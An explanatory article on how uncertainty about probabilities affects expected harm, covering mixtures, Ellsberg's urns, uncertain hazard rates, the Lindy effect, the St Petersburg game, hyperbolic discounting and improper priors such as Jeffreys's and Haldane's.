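# Expected harm when the probabilities are themselves uncertain: improper priors and infinite expectations

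## When does uncertainty about a probability change the expected harm?

Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms from an act or event, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same expected harm as the certain loss of 10 lives. Insurers, engineers and governments use it to compare dangers that differ in both size and likelihood.

Calculating expected harm requires probabilities, and for many of the gravest dangers nobody knows them. An engineer may think a dam's chance of failing this year is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are uncertain in the same way. This uncertainty sometimes makes no difference to the expected harm, but it can also change it by a large factor, make it infinite, or leave it undefined.

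### The basic terms

A water company owns a pump and does not know which of two factories made it. Pumps from the better factory break down in 10% of years, and pumps from the worse one in 30%. With no other information, the company gives each factory a weight of one half. These weights are its *prior*, the distribution over an unknown quantity before seeing any data. Averaged over the two factories, the chance of a breakdown next year is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. This averaging gives the *predictive distribution*, the distribution of the next outcome. If a breakdown costs £1,000 and a year without one costs nothing, the *expectation* of next year's cost is £200.

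Suppose the pump breaks down and the company repairs it. A breakdown was three times as likely with a pump from the worse factory, so the weight on that factory rises from one half to three quarters. The new weights are the *posterior*, the distribution after the data. The predictive chance of another breakdown in the following year is 25%, and the expected cost is £250.

A *mixture* is a weighted average of other distributions. The pump's predictive distribution is a finite mixture with two components. If the breakdown rate could be any number between 0 and 1, the predictive distribution would still be a mixture, but it would have infinitely many components and an integral would replace the sum.

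In all these cases the weights add up to one. An *improper prior* has weights that add up to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution. The simplest example gives every whole number a weight of 1. Giving every number the same positive weight, however small, also produces an infinite total because there are infinitely many whole numbers.

An expectation can be *infinite* although every single outcome is finite. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let the harm be 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible outcome adds exactly 1 to the sum, and the running total passes every limit. (With winnings in place of harms, this is the St Petersburg paradox.)

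If one more coin toss decides whether the amount is a harm or a benefit, the harms alone sum to infinity and so do the benefits. Infinity minus infinity has no value, so the expectation is *undefined*. It is also undefined when the weights are improper, meaning they cannot be scaled to sum to one. If the weights are proper and no outcome is a benefit, there is nothing to subtract, and the expected harm is either a finite number or infinity.

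### A single event

Suppose an event does a fixed harm H if it happens and none if it doesn't. Its probability p is unknown, but it may be p₁ with weight w₁, p₂ with weight w₂, and so on, where the weights sum to one. By the *law of total expectation*, the overall expected harm is the weighted average of the expected harms under each possible value of p.

Under the hypothesis that the probability is p₁, the expected harm is p₁ × H + (1 − p₁) × 0 = Hp₁. Averaging over the hypotheses gives

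expected harm = w₁Hp₁ + w₂Hp₂ + … = H × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) = H × (mean of p).

Only the mean of p affects the expected harm. A probability of exactly 1% gives the same expected harm as one that could be anything from almost zero to 20% but has a mean of 1%. Uncertainty about how to weight the possible values of p doesn't matter by itself either, because averaging over the possible weights again gives a single mean.

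The rule compares distributions with the same mean, but in practice doubt about an estimate often changes the mean. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, observed that a person may act on an estimate of the chance that his estimate of a chance is correct. Suppose an engineer puts the probability of failure at 1% and is 80% confident in the analysis behind that number. The mean also depends on how likely failure is if the analysis is wrong. If that probability is 10%, the mean is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, nearly three times the original estimate. The expected harm rises because the mean is higher, and the spread has no separate effect.

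Matters change if the size of the harm varies along with the probability. Write H now for the average harm if the event happens, which may differ from one hypothesis to the next. Then

expected harm = (mean of p) × (mean of H) + covariance of p and H.

The covariance of the probability p and the harm H is positive when high values of p tend to come with high values of H, negative when they tend to come with low values of H, and zero when H is fixed. Suppose p is 0.1% with weight 0.9 and 9.1% with weight 0.1, so its mean is 1%. If the harm is 10 when p is low and 100 when p is high, its mean is 19. The product of the means is 0.19, but the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.001 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.091 × 100 = 0.919, almost five times as much. The difference of 0.729 is the covariance. If instead the harm is 100 when p is low and 10 when p is high, the product of the means is 0.91 and the expected harm is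 only 0.181.

A positive covariance is plausible wherever one hidden weakness makes an accident both more likely and more severe. A badly built dam, for example, may be more likely to fail and may also fail all at once. If so, multiplying the average chance of failure by the average damage will understate the expected harm.

### Knight and Ellsberg on unknown probabilities

The derivation assumed that someone can supply the weights. That assumption is open to doubt under *deep uncertainty*, where no single probability distribution is known or agreed on, and economists have argued about it for a century.

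Frank Knight, an American economist, distinguished three kinds of probability. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die can be calculated. The chance that a building will burn has to come from records of many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his situation is so nearly unique that past cases don't help, and he has only an estimate. Knight called the first two kinds "risk" because they can be measured, and the third "uncertainty" because it can't. The distinction mattered to him because a business can eliminate measurable risks by pooling them. Champagne makers, for example, lose a roughly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost.

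For a one-off decision, however, Knight thought the distinction made no difference to conduct. His example was a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. If the man has to bet, Knight wrote, he must act as if the chances were equal. This is close to the single-event rule above, with a mean of one half because the man doesn't know the proportions. It fits awkwardly with Knight's remark in the same chapter that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is.

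Four decades later, the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg used almost the same urn. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he described situations in which many reasonable people do not act on any probabilities at all, and do not wish to. Anyone whose choices obey the axioms, which come from the statistician Leonard Savage, behaves as if they had assigned a probability to every uncertain event.

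Ellsberg's first example has two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. Subjects win $100 if they draw a ball of a named colour. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. Yet most of them prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn, whether red or black wins. No probabilities fit this pattern, because it implies that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances must sum to one.

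A second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, even though yellow pays the same whichever bet they choose. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that outcomes common to two options should not affect the choice between them.

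The evidence in the article is informal. Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to people, many of them colleagues, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but he cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman that had similar results. Two details strengthen the finding. Subjects who saw a small sample from the unknown urn, such as two red balls and two black, were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but the pattern remained. Some people, including Savage himself, also kept to their choices after Ellsberg showed them the conflict with the axioms. According to Machina and Siniscalchi's survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), such behaviour is ubiquitous in the real world.

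Ellsberg proposed that people respond to a feature of a gamble besides its payoffs and probabilities. He called it *ambiguity*, and it is high when the evidence behind the probabilities is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. In his account, people facing ambiguity are more cautious and act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply.

For anyone prepared to state a mean for p, the expected harm of a single event still depends on that mean alone. Ellsberg was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that a person can always weigh the rival distributions and merge them into one. Someone who does this for the unknown urn, with no reason to favour either colour, gets a mean of one half and the same expected winnings as for the other urn. Another simple argument for treating the urns alike is that a subject who is free to choose the colour can toss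 a coin for it, and then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg saw that this option might change people's answers, and deliberately did not offer it. His subjects rejected the step from equal expected value to indifference, which belongs to the theory of choice.

With two draws the urns do differ, even for someone with no aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the subject wins only if both draws are red, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The chance of winning is 25% with the 50–50 urn and 33.5% with the unknown urn, if every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Drawing a red ball from the unknown urn is evidence that it has many red balls, so a second red becomes more likely.

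### The same mean over a hundred periods

Most dangers resemble the two draws more than the single bet, because they persist. The probability that an event happens in a given period, if it has not happened yet, is its *hazard rate*. Compare two cases in which the hazard rate stays constant over time:

- In Case A it is 1% per period, for certain.
- In Case B it is 0.1% with weight 0.9 and 9.1% with weight 0.1.

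The mean is 1% in both cases, so they are equivalent for the next period. Over longer periods, some of the figures differ.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event in the next period | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of events in 100 periods, if it can recur | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no event in 100 periods | 37% | 81% |
| Expected wait for the first event, in periods | 100 | 901 |

The chance of getting through 100 periods at a known hazard rate p is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. In Case A that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In Case B it is 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.909¹⁰⁰, or about 81%, nearly all of it from the first term. The expected wait at a known hazard rate is 1/p periods, which gives 100 in Case A and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 11 ≈ 901 in Case B.

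This happens because these quantities are curved functions of p. The graph of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a straight line joining its points at p = 0.1% and p = 9.1% lies above the curve between them. At p = 1%, the line is at 81%, the average for Case B, while the curve is at 37%, the value for Case A. The graph of 1/p also lies below the line joining its two points. Mathematicians call such functions convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. For a single event with a fixed harm H, the graph of Hp is itself a straight line, so the spread does not change the expected harm.

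Following the posterior gives the same result. In Case B, each period without the event is evidence for the low hazard rate. After 50 such periods, the weight on the high rate has fallen from 10% to about 0.1%, and the predictive chance of the event in the next period has fallen from 1% to about 0.11%. In Case A there is nothing to learn about the rate, so the chance stays at 1%.

Whether the uncertainty is good or bad news depends on the kind of harm.

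- If the event can happen only once and does a harm of H, as with the collapse of a dam that nobody would rebuild, expected harm over 100 periods is 0.63H in Case A and 0.19H in Case B. Uncertainty has reduced it.
- If the event can recur and does the same harm each time, expected harm is H in both cases, because expected numbers of events simply add up.
- If the event is a rescue, uncertainty makes things worse. Take a hidden leak that does one unit of damage in every period until an inspector finds it, and let p be the chance of finding it. Expected damage is then the expected wait, 100 units in Case A and 901 in Case B.

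Describing the annual risk as "about 1%, but very uncertain" does not determine the expected harm over a century, because it doesn't specify how probability is distributed around 1% or whether the harm increases linearly with the annual risk.

### Why a ceiling keeps the expected harm finite

The figure of 901 is large but finite, and when harm is bounded, every proper prior gives a finite expected harm. Suppose that no outcome can do more harm than some amount M. The expected harm under any one hypothesis is then at most M, since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Averaging over the hypotheses gives at most w₁M + w₂M + … = M × (w₁ + w₂ + …), which equals M because the weights of a proper prior sum to one. This holds for two hypotheses or infinitely many, whatever the shape of the prior. For the dam that can collapse only once, expected harm lies between 0 and H however little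 anyone knows about the hazard rate.

The leak has no such ceiling, because nothing limits how long it may run. If the smaller hazard rate in Case B falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the larger one rises slightly to keep the mean of p at 1%, the expected wait grows from 901 periods to about 90,000. Lowering the smaller rate further, with the mean still held at 1%, can make the expected wait arbitrarily long. Each of these expected waits is still finite, because it averages two finite waits. When every hypothesis gives a finite wait, the expected wait can be infinite only if there are infinitely many hypotheses, with hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero.

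A deadline reduces the expected damage in Case B from nine times that in Case A to about 1.4 times. If somebody is sure to drain the system after 100 periods, the leak can do at most 100 units of damage, and the expected damage is about 63 units in Case A and 87 in Case B.

Expected harm can therefore be infinite or undefined only if the harm, or the time over which it builds up, is unbounded, or if the weights are improper. Improper weights can make expected harm undefined even when the harm is small and known exactly. For example, if the harm is exactly 1 under every hypothesis, and infinitely many hypotheses each have a weight of 1, the average should be 1. But the weighted sum and the total weight are both infinite, so dividing one by the other gives no defined value.

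## How can an average of finite expectations be infinite?

The expected wait in Case B is finite because it averages two finite waits. An infinite expected wait requires either infinitely many hypotheses or one hypothesis under which the expected wait is already infinite.

### Three kinds of mixture

Suppose that harms are never negative and that the weights w₁, w₂, … sum to one. Let m₁, m₂, … be the expected harm under each hypothesis. The overall expected harm is then w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

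If there are finitely many hypotheses and each has a finite expected harm, the overall expected harm is finite. Whatever the weights, a weighted average of m₁, m₂, … cannot exceed the largest of them.

A single hypothesis with infinite expected harm makes the overall expected harm infinite, however small its weight, provided the weight is above zero. If the weight is w, then for any number N, some finite set of outcomes contributes more than N/w to the expected harm under this hypothesis, because the running total grows without limit. After weighting, those outcomes add more than N to the overall expected harm. No harm is negative, so the other hypotheses cannot offset this, and the overall expected harm is larger than every N.

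Philosophers have discussed this result in the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expectation. Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, since no bank could cover every possible prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the paradox is contagious, because any nonzero probability that the offer is genuine still makes the expectation infinite.

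With infinitely many hypotheses, the overall expected harm can be infinite even though each hypothesis has a finite one. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the expected harms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, each weight times its expected harm is 1, and the sum of these products is infinite. With the same weights but expected harms of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the sum is only 2. For the sum to be infinite, the expected harms have to grow without limit, and fast enough to make up for the shrinking weights.

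People sometimes loosely call this last case a "finite mixture" because every component has a finite mean, even though the mixture has infinitely many components.

### Waiting for an event of unknown probability

Suppose an event has the same probability p in every trial, and p could be anything between 0 and 1. A uniform prior gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. For a known p, the chance of waiting more than n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ and the mean wait is 1/p trials. The mean is finite unless p = 0, and a uniform prior gives no weight to a single point.

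The overall expected wait is the average of 1/p, which is the integral of 1/p from 0 to 1. Integrating from ε to 1 gives ln(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Values of p between 0.1 and 1 contribute ln 10, or about 2.3 trials. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 are a tenth as likely, but the waits are ten times as long, so they contribute another 2.3 trials. Each further tenfold step towards zero adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many steps, so the total is infinite.

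The distribution of the wait itself looks much less alarming. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over the prior gives

chance of waiting more than n trials = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of waiting more than one trial is 1/2, so the median wait is one trial. The chance is 1/10 for more than 9 trials and 1/1,000 for more than 999. The mean wait is the sum of the chances of waiting more than n trials, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This sum is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, but very slowly. If someone stops counting after 100 trials, the expected wait is 5.2 trials. It is 14.4 if they stop after a million and 21.3 after a billion.

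Replacing p with its mean, one half, gives an expected wait of two trials and so hides the infinite average.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same prior in 1814, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each one back. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). The median number of further white balls is n, but the mean is still infinite because even a long run of white balls doesn't rule out that black balls are extremely rare.

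The expected wait for the next black ball becomes finite once one has been drawn, because that draw would have been very unlikely if p were near zero. After one black ball and n white ones, the expected wait is n + 2 draws. For events that recur, like breakdowns or floods, a single occurrence is therefore enough, but a disaster that can happen only once cannot provide this evidence before it happens.

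### The same wait in continuous time

Ord was studying the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for 300 years may well outlast one that has been in print for three. Many explanations of the effect assume that the hazard rate falls as the thing ages. Ord showed that a constant hazard rate can also produce it if nobody knows the rate.

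With a known hazard rate k, the chance of lasting beyond time t is e^(−kt), and the mean lifetime is 1/k. If k is uniform between 0 and some maximum K, averaging over the possible rates gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

where S(t) is the overall chance of lasting beyond t. For large t the exponential term is negligible, and S(t) is very close to 1/(Kt). Doubling t then halves the chance of survival. This is a heavy tail with a tail exponent of 1, exactly at the boundary where the mean becomes infinite. A different K changes the scale but not the exponent, so the mean is infinite for every K.

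Suppose K is 1 per year, so the mean rate is 0.5 per year. The chance of lasting more than 100 years is 1%, but it would be about 2 in 10²² if the rate were known to be 0.5. Nearly all the probability of a very long life comes from the possibility that the rate is very low.

The overall hazard rate falls over time, approaching 1/t, even though the object's own rate stays constant. Ord's example is a radioactive particle of an unknown isotope. As in Case B, each year the particle survives is evidence for a low rate, so an observer's estimate of its remaining life grows even though the particle doesn't change. The same mathematics describes a population whose members have different constant rates, because those with high rates fail first, leaving those with low rates. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long things will last, which starts from an improper prior, also leads to a tail exponent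 of 1.

The infinite mean result assumes a constant hazard rate. Ord also considered rates that change with time as k × t^β, with k again uniform between 0 and K, and found a tail exponent of β + 1. The mean lifetime is therefore finite if the hazard rises with age, however slowly (β > 0), and infinite if it stays constant or falls. Someone unsure whether a hazard rises slightly over time is thus also unsure whether the mean lifetime is finite.

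### How much weight lies near zero

A *gamma* prior shows what happens with more or less weight on low hazard rates. Its density is proportional to k^(a−1) × e^(−bk), where a is called the shape and b sets the scale. Its mean is a/b. Multiplying this density by e^(−kt), the chance of surviving to t at rate k, replaces b with b + t and leaves the shape alone. The average over k works out as

S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

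The tail exponent equals the shape a. Adding up S(t) over all t gives the mean wait, which is b/(a − 1) if a is above 1 and infinite if a is 1 or less.

In *Why wait?*, a study of decisions about delayed rewards, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) write the same formula in terms of the mean hazard rate and the shape. This makes it easy to fix the mean rate and vary only the uncertainty, as the table does for a mean rate of 1% per year.

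| Shape of the gamma prior | Chance of no event in 100 years | Median wait, in years | Mean wait, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | 37% | 69 | 100 |
| 10 | 39% | 72 | 111 |
| 2 | 44% | 83 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 49% | 97 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 58% | 150 | infinite |

Lowering the prior's shape parameter from 1.1 to 1 raises the chance of a quiet century by about one percentage point and the median wait by about three years, but it raises the mean wait from 1,100 years to infinity. Few people could say which of the two priors better describes their beliefs about a rare danger, yet the choice determines whether the expectation is finite.

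The difference comes entirely from hazard rates near zero. The mean wait is the average of 1/k, and 1/k is very large only when k is small. The average is infinite if the prior density is positive at zero, as it is for the uniform prior and for a gamma prior with shape 1. It is finite if the density falls to zero in proportion to any positive power of k.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the posterior after surviving to time t as another gamma distribution, with the same shape and with b + t in place of b. Waiting longer without an event therefore lowers the expected hazard rate from a/b to a/(b + t), but an infinite mean wait stays infinite because the shape doesn't change. If the event occurs, as with the black ball, the shape rises by one and the mean becomes finite.

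### What a lowest possible rate changes

Suppose someone can rule out every hazard rate below a small number ε. If k is uniform between ε and K, the mean wait is

ln(K/ε) / (K − ε).

This is finite for every ε above zero. Ord points out that the tail then eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades. But the mean depends on ε, which may be far too small to measure. With K = 1 per year, the table compares the uniform prior with one whose density is proportional to 1/√k, which puts more weight on low rates.

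| Lowest rate ε, per year | Mean wait in years, uniform prior | Mean wait in years, density proportional to 1/√k |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 32 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 31,600 |

Under the uniform prior, making ε a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9 years to the mean, so an analyst could misjudge the lowest rate by a factor of a million and still get the mean's order of magnitude right. Under the other prior, the mean is exactly 1/√ε years, and an error of a factor of a million in ε changes it by a factor of a thousand. Setting a lowest rate always makes the mean finite, but how far that mean can be trusted depends on how much weight the prior puts near that rate.

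Even under the uniform prior, extremely unlikely cases contribute a large share of the mean. With ε at 10⁻⁹, rates below 10⁻⁶ have a combined probability of about one in a million but account for a third of the expected wait. The median wait is about 1.6 years for all three values of ε.

A longest possible lifetime has a similar effect. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) modelled how long detectable signals from alien technology might last. They used a power law with a minimum of one year and a maximum of a billion years, which they introduced so that the probabilities could sum to one for any exponent. With a tail exponent of 1, their model gives a mean lifetime of 20.7 years. This mean is the same logarithm as in the last row of the table, so raising the maximum would raise it.

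Ord saw this sensitivity as a better objection to infinite means than the complaint that they are unphysical. An expectation summarizes a distribution, and nobody ever has to observe it. He objected that the mean of a distribution with a tail exponent of 1 or less depends on durations far beyond any in the data, where some unmodelled process might cut them off. He considered the median and the 90th percentile safer.

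### The St Petersburg game

An expectation can be infinite even when every probability is known. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expectation, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expectation is infinite. Yet half of all players win $2, three quarters win no more than $4, and everyone wins a finite amount. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version with a die in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. The game is named after the St Petersburg academy's journal, where Daniel Bernoulli published his analysis in 1738.

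According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek and Harris Nover defend the infinite value by considering shortened games. A game stopped after ten tosses has an expectation of $10, one stopped after eleven has an expectation of $11, and so on. The full game is at least as good as every one of these, so no finite price is too high for it.

The player knows that the coin is fair and knows every prize in advance, so no parameter is uncertain. The chance of winning at least x dollars, where x is one of the possible prizes, is 2/x. The tail exponent is therefore 1, as it is for the wait with a uniform hazard rate. Such a tail can come from uncertainty about a parameter, such as a hazard rate or the spread of a normal distribution, but a completely specified gamble can also have one.

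Raising a cap on the prizes increases the expectation about as slowly as lowering the minimum rate increases the mean wait under the uniform prior. If no prize can exceed 2ᵐ dollars, the expectation is m + 1 dollars, which is $21 for a cap of about a million dollars and $31 for a cap of about a billion.

### Uncertain hazard rates and the value of later rewards

The waiting-time formula also appears in the study of *discounting*, the practice of valuing a reward less the later it comes. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from the risk that a promised reward never arrives. If that risk has a known, constant hazard rate λ, a reward due at time t keeps a fraction e^(−λt) of its value. Economists call this exponential discounting. In experiments, however, people discount as if the hazard rate fell as the delay grew.

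Sozou showed that uncertainty about a constant rate is enough to produce this pattern. Take an exponential prior on the rate, which is a gamma prior with a shape of 1, and let its mean be k. The average chance that the reward is still available at time t is then

1/(1 + kt),

a curve known as hyperbolic discounting. Ord notes that the economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to uncertain discount rates in 1998 and found that the effective rate can decline over time.

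*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the money now, but many of the same people would rather have $1.1 million in 366 days than $1 million in 365. The hyperbolic formula with k at 0.2 per day fits both choices. Waiting until tomorrow reduces the present value of the $1.1 million to about $0.92 million, whereas waiting one more day after a year reduces present value by only 0.3%, because a promise that still holds after 365 days probably has a low hazard rate. With a known hazard rate of 0.2 per day, each extra day reduces present value by 18%, so the smaller, earlier sum is better in both cases.

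It is less certain that this is why people discount hyperbolically, though the mathematical result doesn't depend on it. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) cites supporting evidence from Takahashi and colleagues, who found that people's stated probability of receiving a delayed reward decays hyperbolically. But the paper also derives the same curve from simple interest and from the income a person misses while waiting, neither of which involves an unknown hazard. And according to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those measured in humans and animals.

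Hyperbolic discounting always gives a single reward a finite value, but it can give a continuing stream of rewards an infinite one. If a source pays £1 a year until it fails, and its hazard rate is known to be 1% per year, its expected total payment is £100. If the rate instead has an exponential prior with a mean of 1%, the expected total is infinite, because it equals the source's expected lifetime, which is infinite. Ord observes that economists discount the future partly to avoid such infinities, and that uncertain hazard rates can bring them back.

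### Waiting for a disaster

For the hidden leak, an infinite expected wait means infinite expected damage. But when the wait is for a disaster, a longer wait is better, so an infinite expected wait seems very good.

The expected wait for a disaster can be infinite even when the disaster is likely to happen soon, so anyone who knew only the expected wait could badly misjudge the risk. Under the uniform prior on p, for example, the expected wait is infinite, but the disaster strikes in the first period with probability 50% and within nine periods with probability 90%.

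The longer the expected wait for a disaster, the more is lost if it happens tomorrow. Suppose every year before the disaster has the same value and the years after it have none. The expected value of the future is then the value of one year multiplied by the expected number of years before the disaster. If that number is infinite, so is the expected value of the future, and a disaster tomorrow would destroy all of it. A one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster therefore has infinite expected harm, for the same reason that a one-in-a-million chance of playing the St Petersburg game has an infinite expectation. A one-in-two chance also has infinite expected harm, so expected harm cannot rank the two dangers.

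Setting a minimum hazard rate above zero makes these stakes finite. Suppose there is a 1% chance of disaster tomorrow and, if the world survives, the hazard rate is uniform between ε and 1 per century. The expected loss from tomorrow's risk is then about 7 years of future if ε is 10⁻³, 14 years if it is 10⁻⁶, and 21 years if it is 10⁻⁹. With the prior that puts more weight on low rates, the expected losses for the same values of ε are about 32 years, 1,000 years and 31,600 years. The chance of disaster tomorrow is 1% in all six cases, so the differences come only from beliefs about how safe the world might become afterwards.

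## What does an improper prior do to an estimate of harm?

An improper prior has infinite total weight, so it doesn't directly give an expected harm. Statisticians still use such priors because updating them on data often fixes this problem. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by its *likelihood*, the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products. If the likelihood is small enough wherever the prior has too much weight, that sum is finite and the posterior is an ordinary probability distribution.

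### Why statisticians use improper priors

One reason to use an improper prior is that an analyst who knows nothing about a hazard rate λ should arguably reach the same conclusions whether λ is measured per year or per month. A prior density proportional to 1/λ meets this requirement. Its weight on the range from a to b is ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a, and changing units doesn't change that ratio. Rates between 0.1% and 1% therefore get the same weight as rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. There are infinitely many such tenfold ranges, so the total weight is infinite and the prior is improper.

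The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who published his *Theory of Probability* in 1939, also liked that this density keeps its form when the quantity is squared or raised to any other power. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) repeats his example: some methods of measuring the charge of an electron give e, and others give e². If one laboratory measures e and uses the prior 1/e, and another measures e² and uses the prior 1/e², they start from the same beliefs. Martin Weitzman's work on climate economics also relies on a prior of this kind.

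Jeffreys later gave a more general rule, which makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply an observation distinguishes neighbouring values of the parameter. The rule gives equivalent priors however the analyst expresses the parameter. For the probability p of an event, *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) gives the Fisher information of one trial as 1/(p(1 − p)), so Jeffreys's prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This prior is proper, but the same rule gives improper priors for the mean of a normal distribution and for the rate of a recurring event.

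Statisticians also treat improper priors as convenient limits of proper ones. A normal prior approaches a flat prior on the whole number line as it spreads out further and further. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) describes a general result of this kind. If an improper prior gives a proper posterior for the data in hand, the posteriors from versions of that prior cut off at finite bounds converge to it as the bounds widen. Someone weighing a parcel can thus ignore how heavy parcels could possibly be.

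### Three possible outcomes

A single improper prior can give a finite expected harm, an infinite one or no answer, depending on the data. For example, if the rate λ of a recurring event has the prior 1/λ, and 80 years of records contain S events, the posterior density is proportional to λ^(S−1) × e^(−80λ). If S is 0, this density has an infinite integral, so it gives no expected value. If S is at least 1, it is a gamma distribution with shape S, and the expected number of events next year is S/80. The expected wait for the next event is 80/(S − 1) years if S is above 1, and infinite if S is 1.

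| Events in 80 years | Posterior | Expected events next year | Expected wait for the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | proper | 0.025 | 80 years |
| 1 | proper | 0.0125 | infinite |
| 0 | improper | no answer | no answer |

With one event on record, an analyst can still estimate next year's harm if each event does a fixed amount of damage. But if the event is one that stops ongoing damage, like the discovery of the hidden leak, the expected damage before it happens is infinite.

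With no events, the posterior is proportional to e^(−80λ)/λ. The exponential factor sharply reduces the weight on high rates but stays close to 1 for rates near zero, where the prior already had infinite weight. The posterior therefore can't be normalized, and the expected harm is undefined. An infinite expectation would be more informative, because it would mean that the expected harm exceeds every finite amount.

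Some improper priors give a proper posterior even when the count is zero. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* points out that Jeffreys overlooked the problem with 1/λ, but that his alternative, 1/√λ, gives a proper posterior for every possible count. After 80 years with no events, that posterior is a gamma distribution with shape 1/2. The expected number of events next year is then 0.5/80, or about 0.006, and the expected wait for the next event is infinite.

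### Eighty trials without the event

Suppose a procedure has gone through 80 trials without an accident, and an accident would kill 1,000 people. If every trial has the same chance p of an accident, the likelihood of this record is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The expected harm of the next trial is 1,000 times the posterior mean of p.

The uniform prior gives a posterior proportional to (1 − p)⁸⁰. From 0 to 1, the integral of p(1 − p)⁸⁰ is 1/(81 × 82) and the integral of (1 − p)⁸⁰ is 1/81. The posterior mean is their ratio, 1/82, or 1.2%, which gives an expected loss of about 12 lives. This is Laplace's urn result, 1/(n + 2), with n = 80. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* gives the general form, *Laplace's rule of succession*. After x events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (x + 1)/(n + 2), as if the record contained two extra trials, one with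 the event and one without.

The uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior both belong to the *beta* family, whose densities are proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After n trials without the event, a beta prior gives a posterior mean of a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior has a = b = 1, so with n = 80 its posterior mean is 1/82, or 1.2%. Jeffreys's prior has a = b = 1/2, which gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%, about half as large.

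The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1932 a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which corresponds to a = b = 0. It is attractive because the posterior mean equals the observed frequency, so 3 events in 80 trials give 3/80. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist note in *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) that this frequency is also the best unbiased estimate in classical statistics. But after 80 trials with no event, the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)⁷⁹/p. Near zero this behaves like 1/p, so its integral is infinite, as the average wait is under the uniform prior, and no constant can scale it to a total of one.

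Putting a = b = 0 into the formula for the mean gives 0/80, and Jeffreys concluded that a zero count under Haldane's prior puts all the weight on p = 0. Proper priors give estimates closer to zero as they approach Haldane's. With a and b both at 0.1, the chance of an accident in the next trial is 0.12%. At 0.01 it is 0.012%, and at 0.001 it is 0.0012%. The record of 80 trials is the same each time, so an analyst could justify almost any small number by choosing the prior.

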